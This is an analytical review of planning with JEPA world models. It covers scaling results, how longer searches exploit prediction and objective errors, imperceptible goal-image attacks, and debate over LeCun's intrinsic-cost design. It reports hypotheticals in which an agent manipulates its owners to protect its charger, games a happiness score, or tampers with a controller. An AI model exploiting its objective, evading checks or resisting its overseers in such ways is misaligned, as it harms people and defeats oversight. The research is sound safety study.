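In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) kept the encoder frozen and scaled only the predictor, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained on about 15,000 hours of video from 23 datasets, covering 12 kinds of robot. They chose V-JEPA 2.1 as the encoder because predictors built on its predecessor, V-JEPA 2, did not improve predictably with size, which is another sign that the encoder's training matters.

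Their scaling law describes prediction error. The researchers gave each model the first images of a recording from an unfamiliar scene, together with the actions that followed, and had it predict nine steps ahead. The error L is the average absolute difference between the predicted embeddings and the encoder's embeddings of the real images. With C as the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the best achievable error follows

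L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. Zholus and colleagues fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters, then predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. On DROID recordings, the predictions were off by only 0.0006. With the constants for DROID, L falls from roughly 0.29 at 10²⁰ operations to 0.23 at 10²², while E is 0.218. Because the largest models are already close to E, Zholus and colleagues expect further progress to depend more on new and varied data than on parameters.

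Lower prediction error led to better planning, but the effect depended on how the models were trained. In one simulated task, a kitchen appliance stood between the robot arm and its target. When models were trained to predict only two steps ahead on their own outputs, reward rose only weakly with compute, and a 300-million-parameter model beat one with a billion. When the final phase of training used ten-step predictions and sharper images, reward rose steadily with compute, although models below 300 million parameters still got stuck on the wrong side of the appliance.

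A harder task was to push an object towards a target position. No model succeeded until training compute reached about 10²² operations. The criterion for success was lenient, since the object only had to move towards its target.

On a real arm with a single goal photograph, the two largest models had these success rates:

| Predictor | Grasping | Lifting an object | Picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
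| 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |

This is the strongest evidence that scale helps these planners, and it includes results on physical robots. But it doesn't show whether the objective is safe when a planner searches harder. The scaling law measures error on actions that people or existing policies had already taken. A planner chooses its own actions and favours those with the best predicted results, including some that look good only because the prediction is wrong. Zholus and colleagues also fixed the search settings for each robot, apart from a longer horizon for harder tasks, so their results don't show what happens when the same model is used with a much larger search.

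The law also treats the encoder's embedding as the correct answer. If the encoder gives a poster of the goal nearly the same embedding as the goal itself, a predictor with zero error will reproduce that mistake exactly, and better prediction will help the planner find the poster more reliably.

### A wall between start and goal

Even with perfect perception and prediction, the distance to the goal embedding can be a poor measure of progress. Suppose a ball is 1 metre to the left of a wall, and its goal is directly opposite, 1 metre to the right of the wall. The only doorway is 6 metres further along. An image of the ball pressed against the wall looks much like the goal image, because the ball is only 1 metre from its goal position. An image of the ball in the doorway looks less like the goal image, even though the ball is then halfway along the route.

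Assume for simplicity that embedding distance follows straight-line distance and that the ball moves 1 metre per step. The route through the doorway is about 12.2 metres long.

| Plan | Distance from the goal at the end of the plan |
|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 2.0 m |
| Move to the wall and stop | 1.0 m |
| Follow the route for 3 steps | 3.3 m |
| Follow the route for 6 steps | 6.0 m |
| Follow the route for 12 steps | 0.2 m |

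A planner that looks 3 or 6 steps ahead will press the ball against the wall, because every plan that starts towards the doorway ends further from the goal. When it replans, it faces the same choice and stays there. It needs to look 12 steps ahead for the correct route to score best.

Longer plans also depend on longer predictions. Terver and colleagues bound the error after H steps by

δ · (Λ^H − 1) / (Λ − 1)

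where δ is the largest error in a single step and Λ (other than 1) is the most by which the predictor can magnify a difference between two inputs. With δ = 0.01 and Λ = 1.5, the bound is 0.05 after 3 steps, 0.21 after 6 and 2.6 after 12. Reducing δ to a tenth cuts the 12-step bound to 0.26. A better predictor can therefore make up for a misleading cost by letting the planner see past the detour. This may be part of why RoboJEPA's larger models got around the kitchen appliance, since the cost was still the raw distance to the goal embedding.

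Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, tested the problem in two simple worlds, a wall with a doorway and a U-shaped maze. Their frozen encoder, I-JEPA ViT-H/14, is larger than any in Terver and colleagues' size comparison. To separate the cost from prediction error, they rendered an image of the ball at every permitted position and measured each image's embedding distance to the goal image. The distances were useful near the goal, but further away they often favoured positions on the wrong side of the wall. DINOv2 ViT-S/14 had the same weakness, and which encoder did better depended on the goal.

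Planners that use gradient descent to minimize the cost are especially vulnerable. In Terver and colleagues' version of the wall task, gradient descent solved at most about 1% of episodes, while the cross-entropy method solved 64% with DINO-WM and 79% with their own model. Some failed agents pushed into the wall, and others moved to the edge of the image, where the cost had a local minimum.

### Learning a better cost

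Mylonas and Spyropoulos's remedy leaves the encoder and the predictor unchanged. They add a small network, called an adapter, that transforms each patch vector before the planner measures the distance:

c(z, g) = average of (A(z) − A(g))² over all patches and coordinates

At first the adapter A changes nothing, so the planner starts with the raw cost. The researchers begin with starting positions near the goal, where this cost works, and let the planner collect attempts. On a route that reached the goal, later images should usually have a lower cost than earlier ones. The training loss for such a pair is

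max(0, m + c(later) − c(earlier))

where m is a required margin. If m is 0.1 and the earlier image costs 0.5, a later image with a cost of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.3. The loss reaches zero once the later image costs 0.4 or less. The researchers then move the starting positions further out and repeat, using the improved cost to collect the next set of attempts. Failed attempts also contribute some pairs, ranked by how close their images come to successful routes.

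They compared the two costs on the same 50 start-and-goal pairs in each world, with the same search settings.

| Test | Raw distance | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Wall and doorway, all cases | 27 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Goal in the same room | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Goal in the other room | 6 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| U-shaped maze, all cases | 41 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| U-shaped maze, detour needed | 16 of 25 | 23 of 25 |

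Nearly all of the improvement is in cases where the ball has to go around something. The improvement also held when the wall and doorway were moved. For pairs of positions in the room opposite the goal, the raw cost identified the one with the shorter route 48.5% of the time, about chance. The adapter raised this to 77.1%.

These results show that the frozen embedding already contained the information needed for a much better cost. However, the method needed 6,121 attempts for the wall task, and each had to be checked for success. A simulator can do that exactly, but if a camera-based judge counted failures as successes, the adapter would learn to lower the cost along the routes leading to those failures. The number of starting positions also grows quickly with the complexity of the task. A ball has two coordinates, while a robot arm with several loose objects on a table has dozens.

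Other researchers also replace visual similarity with a measure of the effort still needed to reach the goal. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) trains the encoder so that distance in embedding space approximates this effort. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) learns from the number of steps between two images in a recording. Its distance from A to B can differ from its distance from B to A, unlike an ordinary distance between embeddings. This matters for tasks that can't be undone, like breaking an egg.

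Irrelevant details can also distort the planning objective. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) changed only the background of a maze at test time, and DINO-WM's success rate fell from 80% to as low as 48%. They then trained a small encoder on top of the frozen one to give similar embeddings to states that lead to similar futures. With this encoder, which reduced each patch from 384 numbers to 32, success stayed between 76% and 86% across the changed backgrounds. Toso and colleagues argue that larger vision models alone can't fully solve this problem, because these models also encode details irrelevant to control. Their argument is plausible, but they did not compare encoder sizes.

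### Which quantity improves with size?

Prediction has the clearest trend. RoboJEPA's prediction error fell smoothly as predictor size increased more than 300-fold, and planning improved as well. But the encoder was fixed, so this result doesn't show whether larger encoders help.

Perception probably improves with encoder size as well, and planners seem to benefit from larger encoders when the scenes are realistic. The evidence is more limited and consists mainly of Terver and colleagues' offline scores on DROID, where the predictor grew too.

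There is no good evidence that a larger encoder makes the planning cost match the goal more closely. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.50 between embedding distance and the true distance from a simulated robot's hand to its goal position, over 5,561 planning decisions. Pooling decisions from 100 episodes with different goal images may understate the agreement within each episode, but a cost that tracks the true distance this loosely could still lead the planner to make many mistakes.

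Better prediction doesn't remove this problem. In *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a robot-arm planner built on V-JEPA 2.1 succeeded 35.2% of the time, and a different predictor on the same encoder raised this to 58.3%. Slot-JEPA, which organizes its predictions around objects, reached 86.1%. The paper also computed goal distance from camera images recorded after each action, so prediction error played no part. These distances still tracked the hand's true distance from the goal less closely with V-JEPA 2.1 than with Slot-JEPA.

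A direct test would take little compute. Mylonas and Spyropoulos's measurement uses rendered positions, without a predictor or planner, so someone could repeat it with every size of DINOv2 to see whether the larger ones rank the far side of the wall any better. Until then, the adapter is the better-supported way to improve the cost. A larger predictor mostly helps the planner minimize whatever cost it has.

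## What happens when a world-model agent searches harder?

A planner that searches longer finds plans with a lower predicted cost. This helps only if a low predicted cost means that the plan will work. For any plan, let ẑ be the embedding that the world model predicts for its end, z the embedding of the camera image once the robot has carried it out, and g the goal embedding. Then

predicted cost = ‖ẑ − g‖²

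reached cost = ‖z − g‖²

The prediction gap is the difference between these two costs, which is an error in the world model. The objective gap is the mismatch between a low reached cost and the outcome the person wanted, which is an error in the objective. A better world model can narrow the prediction gap but can't affect the objective gap.

*PhyLatent* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each on Cube, a task in which a simulated arm moves a cube to a target. The world model was LeWorldModel (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same kind of planning cost as DINO-WM but trains its own small encoder of about 5 million parameters instead of using a frozen pretrained one. Zeng and colleagues took failed attempts, reset the simulator to the moment of decision, and carried out another plan that the search had already considered.

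| Example | Plan | Predicted cost | Reached cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction gap | Planner's choice | 2.87 | 227.16 | Failure |
| Prediction gap | Alternative | 55.00 | 81.32 | Success |
| Objective gap | Planner's choice | – | 207.37 | Failure, cube 10.00 cm from the target |
| Objective gap | Alternative | – | 345.24 | Success, cube 1.49 cm from the target |

In the prediction-gap example, the successful plan has the lower reached cost, but the failed plan has the lower predicted cost. In the objective-gap example, even an agent with a perfect world model would have preferred to leave the cube 10 centimetres away. Zeng and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common either gap is.

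### Why search finds the errors

A world model is trained on recorded actions, but the planner can choose actions unlike them. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that nothing in the planner's objective keeps its choices close to the recordings, so the search concentrates on actions that the model's errors make look better than they are.

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that a planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers. A simple version of the argument goes as follows. Let Ĉ be the predicted cost and C the reached cost. The planner picks plan a, while plan b has the lowest reached cost of all the plans considered. Because the planner preferred a, Ĉ(a) is no higher than Ĉ(b), and so

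C(a) − C(b) ≤ [C(a) − Ĉ(a)] + [Ĉ(b) − C(b)] ≤ 2 · max |C − Ĉ|

Suppose a model's predictions are within 0.01 of the truth for every plan except one, where the prediction is off by 5. The planner loses at most 0.02 as long as its search misses that plan, but the bound rises to 10 once the search includes it. The average error is almost the same in both cases.

The same reasoning applies to the objective gap, since a planner with perfect predictions will still choose a false positive, such as the poster, if its embedding is closest to the goal's.

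### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026) provide the most direct measurements of this effect in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. They ran the cross-entropy method on released world models, considering 300 candidate plans in each round of search and keeping the best 30. After every round, they carried out the current plan in the simulator from the starting position, without replanning. They tested 148 problems on DINO-WM's Wall task, where an agent has to go through a door into another room.

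| Rounds of search | Plans considered | Success on Wall |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (the best round) | 3,300 | 56% |
| 30 (the standard setting) | 9,000 | 39% |
| 60 | 18,000 | 28% |

Over the 30 standard rounds, the predicted cost kept falling, but the reached cost rose after round 11. The pattern resembles Gao and colleagues' curves for language models. With LeWorldModel, the declines were much smaller, from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another task with two rooms and a door.

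The effect of searching harder depends on more than the number of plans. With 900 candidates in each of 30 rounds, the planner considered 27,000 plans and solved 45% of the Wall problems, slightly more than when it considered 9,000. Extra rounds probably do more harm than extra candidates because each round moves the search further towards whatever the model rates highly. To check this, Tian and colleagues carried out 50 candidates from a single round and compared their predicted and reached costs. At round 10, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their reached costs. At round 20, only 44% did, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors.

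They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when carried out. A planner's adversarial rate is the share of problems on which the final plan fails, among those that the plan from at least one round solved. They measured this rate for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. MPPI, the other planner, averages its candidate plans, giving more weight to those that score better on the planning objective. JEPA-WM is Terver and colleagues' model.

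| World model | Task | Planner | Solved in some round | Failed by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | Cross-entropy | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | Cross-entropy | 152 | 25 | 16% |
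| JEPA-WM | Wall | Cross-entropy | 104 | 15 | 14% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | Cross-entropy | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | Cross-entropy | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | Cross-entropy | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | Cross-entropy | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The rate overstates the harm from extra search. On Wall, the cross-entropy method solved 122 problems in at least one round, but only about 83 in its best single round (round 11) and 58 with its final plan (round 30). Continuing the search after round 11 therefore caused a net loss of about 25 problems, not the 64 counted in the rate. The rest of the rate comes from problems that the planner solved in one round and failed in another, with no overall decline.

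### Wrong positions in the training data

DINO-WM uses the same frozen encoder on its three tasks, yet its adversarial rate with the cross-entropy method is 52% on Wall and zero on the other two. Tian and colleagues traced the difference to an error in the released Wall data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicted that an action would change the agent's position by half the true amount. In the adversarial plans, the planner exploited this underestimate by choosing actions that were too large.

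Fine-tuning DINO-WM on corrected positions raised the final plan's success from 39% to 82% and cut the adversarial rate to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the original positions barely helped, reaching 42% on a subset of 50 problems. The error was in the recorded positions, so a better encoder alone would not have fixed it.

These experiments are good evidence of the prediction gap but much weaker evidence of the objective gap, because Tian and colleagues measured both predicted and reached cost as distances in the same embedding space. If the encoder placed a failed outcome close to the goal, the reached cost would be low too. The experiments also didn't vary encoder size. The smaller declines on other tasks may have different causes. On Cube, for instance, only 3% of the actions were outside the range of the training data, and limiting all actions to that range left the adversarial rate at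 16%.

### Why the model's own predictions don't reveal a bad plan

One possible safeguard is to reject plans whose predicted future looks unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues tested several novelty scores for this using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

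| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of the other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The planner had already searched for a predicted future that ends at the goal, and the goal is an ordinary place. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real image is, even though the actions wouldn't produce that end.

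### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues use this mismatch in their repair, the round-trip check. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates which actions would lead from the first to the second. If the estimate differs from the planned actions, the program penalizes the plan.

These world models predict one state for every block of five actions, so the network can only recover the sum of the five actions. Moving 1 unit five times and moving 5 units once can both end in the same place. On TwoRoom, the network's estimates explained 96% of the variation in the sums, while a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than always guessing the average.

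Suppose, as an invented example, that a plan's actions add up to 10 in some block, but the predicted states look like a movement of 5. The squared mismatch is 25. If the actions had added up to 5, the mismatch would be zero. The check only has to penalize the bad plan by more than the advantage the model mistakenly gives it, so it doesn't have to identify every bad plan.

On Wall, the check raised the final plan's success rate from 39% to 76% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%, without retraining the world model. It added at most 3.1% to planning time on the tasks where the researchers measured it. Stopping at the best round gave only 56% success. An ensemble that penalized plans when its five predictors gave different predictions reached 61%. Four of the five were retrained versions of the original, and if they learned from the same wrong positions, they would share its main error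 and make similar predictions for many of the bad plans.

| Search | Wall, no check | Wall, with check | Cube, no check | Cube, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 candidates, 30 rounds | 39% | 76% | 64% | 79% |
| 900 candidates, 30 rounds | 45% | 78% | 59% | 78% |
| 300 candidates, 60 rounds | 28% | 65% | 64% | 82% |

On Wall, success with the check was 11 points lower after 60 rounds than after 30. The check's penalty is part of the score that the planner minimizes, so a long enough search may find plans that satisfy both the model and the check. The check also lowered success where nothing needed fixing, from 100% to 92% for DINO-WM on PointMaze and from 67% to 52% for JEPA-WM on Push-T. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate before using the check.

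### How much replanning helps

When a robot replans, a new camera image replaces the predicted state with the real one, so prediction errors don't keep accumulating. On Wall, a second plan raised the cross-entropy method's success to 88%, compared with 89% with the check. The standard replanning procedure for Wall also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the decline begins. On Cube, replanning without the check succeeded 70% of the time, and adding the check raised that to 81%.

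Replanning helps less with the objective gap, because the next search minimizes the same misleading distance, as in Mylonas and Spyropoulos's wall task. It also can't undo permanent damage. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) tested agents that replanned after every action in four simulated environments, some with irreversible events. With ordinary embedding distance, agents failed on the most distant goals 38–52% of the time in the Cup environment and 41–76% in the Cliff environment. Most of these failures were irreversible events. A distance that included how hard it was to get back reduced the failure rates to 0% and 1%.

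### When a better search helps

A stronger search can also reduce failures. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed how the planner generates candidate plans, but kept the world model, the cost function and the number of candidates the same. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 55% of the original failures were avoidable without a better model (the lower bound at 95% confidence is 38%).

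The usual planner draws each of the five actions in a block independently. These random movements largely cancel out, so the planner rarely tries a sustained movement. The average action in a block has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the Push-T training data. Yin and colleagues instead draw one action per block and repeat it five times, which raises the standard deviation to 1. When they reduced it to 0.45, the improvement disappeared.

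These results are compatible with the decline Tian and colleagues measured. Yin and colleagues' agents could plan up to three times, and their searches on Wall stopped after 10 rounds. Their 55% also includes two kinds of avoidable failure: good plans the search missed and bad plans the model scored too highly.

A separate experiment measured overrated plans on 24 Push-T problems with JEPA-WM. The cross-entropy method returns the average of its best candidates, while another planner, NG, returns the single candidate with the lowest predicted cost.

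| Planner and actions within a block | Movements outside the training range | Median predicted cost | Median reached cost | Successes out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, five independent actions | 0% | 0.089 | 0.147 | 17 |
| Cross-entropy, one action repeated | 0.7% | 0.075 | 0.081 | 21 |
| NG, five independent actions | 5.6% | 0.123 | 0.278 | 11 |
| NG, one action repeated | 35.4% | 0.132 | 0.535 | 6 |

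Repeating the actions helped the cross-entropy method and hurt NG, whose reached cost rose to four times its predicted cost. Averaging probably protects a planner because an extreme candidate has little influence on the average. The two planners also search differently, so averaging may not fully explain the difference in results.

### Judging plans instead of optimizing them

A world model may be good enough to choose between sensible plans but still fail when an agent searches for the highest-scoring plan. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AntMaze, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. It used H-JEPA, a frozen world model whose upper levels set intermediate goals for the lower ones.

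H-JEPA's usual planner adjusts its actions by gradient descent on the predicted cost. In 720 situations, the first 10 steps reduced the average error actually reached from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it had risen to 23.4, although the predicted error had kept falling. The researchers then compared three sources of plans in 300 situations. For each source, the model ranked eight plans, and the simulator carried out all eight.

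| Source of the plans | Correlation between predicted and actual ranking | Model picks the best of eight | Reached error of the model's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Recorded movements from similar situations | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Plans from a trained generator | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

A random choice would be the best plan 12.5% of the time. The model's rankings were useless for plans from a long gradient search, probably because the search had already removed the real differences between them and left mostly errors. The recorded movements were easier to rank but often went the wrong way, because the researchers had chosen them without regard to the goal.

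CriticJEPA trains the generator on recorded sequences of actions. Given the starting state and the state the actions led to, which serves as the goal, the generator learns to produce similar actions. CriticJEPA then uses the world model to choose among the generator's proposals. A second version first improves each proposal with five gradient steps, adding a penalty for moving far from the original.

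| Method on AntMaze | Success | Computation per episode, in trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 67.6% | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no choice | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| World model chooses from many proposals | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| Five gradient steps, then choice | 89.1% | 5.11 |

In a test on one of the three AntMaze models, success rose from 84.0% with no gradient steps to 94.7% with two, then fell to 90.7% with twenty. On Cube, a single proposal succeeded every time, so the improvement there came from the generator rather than from the model's evaluation of proposals.

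An agent that uses this method chooses from plans resembling its recordings, so it may miss a good plan that doesn't resemble them. The method also doesn't reduce the objective gap, since the world model still ranks the plans by their distance to the goal embedding.

### When the prediction is right and the plan still fails

Min, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the same plans twice to separate the gaps in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. For each of 64 starting positions per task, they ran 300 candidate plans in a simulator and computed both the predicted and the reached cost of each plan. The table gives the average rank correlation of each cost with the physical distance from the goal, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

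| Task | DINO-WM, predicted cost | DINO-WM, reached cost | LeWorldModel, predicted cost | LeWorldModel, reached cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| TwoRoom | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Reacher | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Cube | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

On Push-T and TwoRoom, much of the ranking is lost during prediction, so a better world model should help. On Cube, even the reached cost is useless for ranking these plans. Min and colleagues found the same for all five kinds of world model they tested, two of which use a frozen DINOv2 encoder.

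This is a hard test because the candidates came from the last round of LeWorldModel's own search. The search had already discarded plans with a high predicted cost, and the remaining ones may differ only slightly. LeWorldModel still solved 64% of Cube episodes in the same paper, so its cost must be useful at some stage. But by the last round, the cost gives the planner almost no guidance towards a physically better result, so further search is unlikely to help.

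One reason may be a lack of precision. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, found that four world models encoded the position of the robot's hand with a larger error than the task's definition of success allowed. If success means being within 2 centimetres and the embedding is only accurate to 3, the cost won't reliably differ between success and failure.

The embedding distance can stop changing far from the goal. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LeWorldModel's embedding of Push-T, moving the block by 16 pixels produces 59% of the typical distance between two unrelated scenes, and moving it by 32 pixels produces 88%. The image is 224 pixels wide, so over most of it the embedding distance barely indicates whether the block is getting closer to the goal.

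Real planners also have trouble with walls. In *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026), LeWorldModel's planner reached distant TwoRoom goals only 1.7% of the time, and in the example shown it stopped near the wall. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) improved planning with the same model by replacing only the objective, which is strong evidence that the model's predictions weren't the main problem.

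The goal can also cause the gap. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, one goal image for a physical robot arm showed a cube in a cup but not which of two cups, and the arm used the wrong one. With ambiguous goal images like this, the robot completed 12 of 30 trials. Adding a written instruction raised this to 26.

None of these experiments measures whether the objective gap widens as the search gets longer. An experiment could test this by replacing the world model with a simulator, so that every prediction is correct. Any decline in success with more rounds of search would then come from the objective.

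### Altered goal images

The objective can also go wrong if someone tampers with the goal. Bhosikar and colleagues showed that changes to a goal image too small for a person to notice can make LeWorldModel's planner pursue a different arrangement of objects. On Push-T, success fell from 87% to 32%, while random noise of twice the size had almost no effect. The world model and the search worked normally, but the planner was minimizing the distance to the wrong embedding. A monitor that flags surprising camera images would miss this, because the world model never predicts the goal image, so there is no prediction to compare it with.

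LeWorldModel's encoder is far smaller than DINOv2 and was trained only on recordings of the task, so these figures may not apply to large pretrained encoders. With either kind of encoder, a longer search offers no protection, because it only brings the agent closer to the false goal.

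## What can be done when the objective cannot be trusted at its maximum?

This question matters most for agents that keep their world model and their objective in separate modules, because these agents search for whatever scores best on the objective. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes the best-known design of this kind.

### LeCun's cost module

In LeCun's design, a perception module turns sensor data into a state vector s, a world model predicts later states, and an actor searches for the actions whose predicted states have the lowest total cost. The cost of a state has two parts:

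C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which the designers write and nothing changes afterwards. LeCun's suggestions include costs for overheating, for a low battery and for seeing people in pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. TC is the trainable critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost so that the agent doesn't have to run its world model far ahead. The program stores each state with its time and intrinsic cost, and later trains the critic to reduce

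(IC(s at time t + δ) − TC(s at time t))²

Suppose a robot leaves its charger at noon and an hour later has an intrinsic cost of 8 because its battery is nearly empty. If the critic predicted 2 from the noon state, its loss is 36, and training raises its prediction for similar states.

LeCun keeps the intrinsic cost fixed to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of terms, and another module, the configurator, adjusts the weights to suit the task, so a fixed term can still lose its influence. If a near-collision adds 5 to the total cost at full weight, it adds 0.05 at a weight of 0.01, and the agent will accept the near-collision to reduce the task cost by 0.1.

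In the lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) added guardrail objectives, immutable cost terms meant to ensure safety. The task objective measures the distance to the goal at the end of a plan, while the guardrails apply to every predicted state along the way. They could therefore penalize a robot for breaking a plate even if it later swept the pieces out of view. LeCun writes that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction", but the same slides list learning cost modules and planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve. Guardrails also work from predicted state vectors, so a rule about keeping away from people has no effect if the vector doesn't encode the person.

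### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost. He starts with the terms for hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that minimizes the cost of a low battery has a reason to ensure that nobody can keep it from the charger, and a capable one might do so by charming or outmanoeuvring its owners.

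LeCun's paper describes the terms that are supposed to make the agent kind in only a few phrases, so Byrnes fills in the details. In his version, people label video frames according to whether someone is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict the labels, and the designers freeze it and put it in the intrinsic cost. An agent that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin might get the highest possible score for joy and praise.

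According to Byrnes, the frozen network can go wrong when it scores situations unlike its labelled frames, and the critic can go wrong when it evaluates plans unlike anything in its memory. The agent's search makes both problems worse because it favors cases where an error improves the score. In one of his examples, the agent edits films of happy people until some odd texture produces an extremely good score.

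Byrnes's replies in the discussion under the post suggest that he doesn't expect a better encoder to solve this problem. One reader pointed out that LeCun's cost module takes the world model's representations as input, not raw pixels. Byrnes agreed that this might make the frozen network generalize better, but expected people to have trouble labelling representations they can't interpret. Another reader suggested training a small classifier on the embeddings of a large pretrained video model. Byrnes had assumed something like that from the start, since pretraining is standard practice, and wrote that "this step is not where the hard unsolved technical problems are".

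LeCun does not seem to have answered Byrnes directly. His slides propose solving alignment by trial and error in sandboxed systems, and compare writing objectives to making laws. In Forlini's (2026) interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes for OpenAI's agents hacking the company Hugging Face, and said that the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked to do. The incident is weak evidence about his own design, because those agents are built on language models, which he wants to replace. But it still counts against a plan that depends on testing objectives in sandboxes.

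In *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, Roman Leventov (2023) proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" that records how much the social terms and the self-interested terms usually contribute to a plan's cost in each context. If self-interest plays an unusually large part in a plan, the controller makes the agent reconsider at a higher level. Leventov concedes that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. He also suggests training critics to judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, science and epistemology, but Byrnes replied that he had no idea what code to write for them.

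Byrnes's first argument is about agents that can plan far ahead and invent things, so it has little bearing on a robot arm bolted to a bench. His second argument already applies to small planners, as Tian and colleagues showed with adversarial plans in the case of world-model errors. He grants that a good intrinsic cost may exist, because people have innate drives and are often kind. But in a later forum reply, *we don't tend to imagine humans directly building superintelligence*, he called it hopeless to look for a reward function that people can rely on "all the way to ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

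### Separate modules with a shared encoder

A separate objective is easier to examine than one spread through a policy's weights. Designers can run it on stored images, search for false positives before the robot moves, and compare two objectives on the same predicted futures. Byrnes thinks it matters that engineers know where the world model and the value function are in memory. A reader replied that the module labels can mislead, because an actor or critic may learn to do some of the other modules' work during training.

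The field may also be moving towards less separation between an agent's parts. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains one model both to predict the next embedding and to propose actions. Compared with earlier planners of this type, it raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and planned 32 times faster. Gains like these give designers a strong reason to train the parts together, even if this makes them harder to examine individually.

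Even where the modules are separate, they often share an encoder. LeCun's cost module receives its states from the perception module and the world model, and DINO-WM computes its cost in the same embedding space it uses for perception and prediction. If the encoder barely registers a glass vase, the planner doesn't take the vase into account, the world model doesn't predict that it will fall, and the cost doesn't rise when it breaks.

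A second encoder for evaluation helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first encoder's. If each encoder misses 1% of such objects independently, both miss the same one in 1 case out of 10,000. If the second encoder also misses half of the objects the first one misses, both fail in 1 case out of 200. The convergence that Huh and colleagues describe therefore makes large encoders less useful for checking each other, even though each may be better on its own.

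The second encoder also can't be used directly during planning, because the world model predicts only the first encoder's embeddings. Designers can train a second predictor, or decode the predicted embeddings into images, though the decoder may invent or drop the important detail. Otherwise the second encoder can be applied only to real camera images, after the robot has acted.

### Replacing the encoder

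Upgrading the objective sounds like swapping one module for a better one, but the coordinates of an embedding have no fixed meaning across encoders. Suppose an old encoder gives the goal image the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and a new one gives the same image (−0.8, 0.6). If the program still compares against the stored vector, the cosine similarity of a perfect success is

0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0

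If the new embeddings have a different length, the program will probably crash, which is safer than running with a meaningless goal. Designers can avoid both problems by storing goal images and embedding them again after the upgrade.

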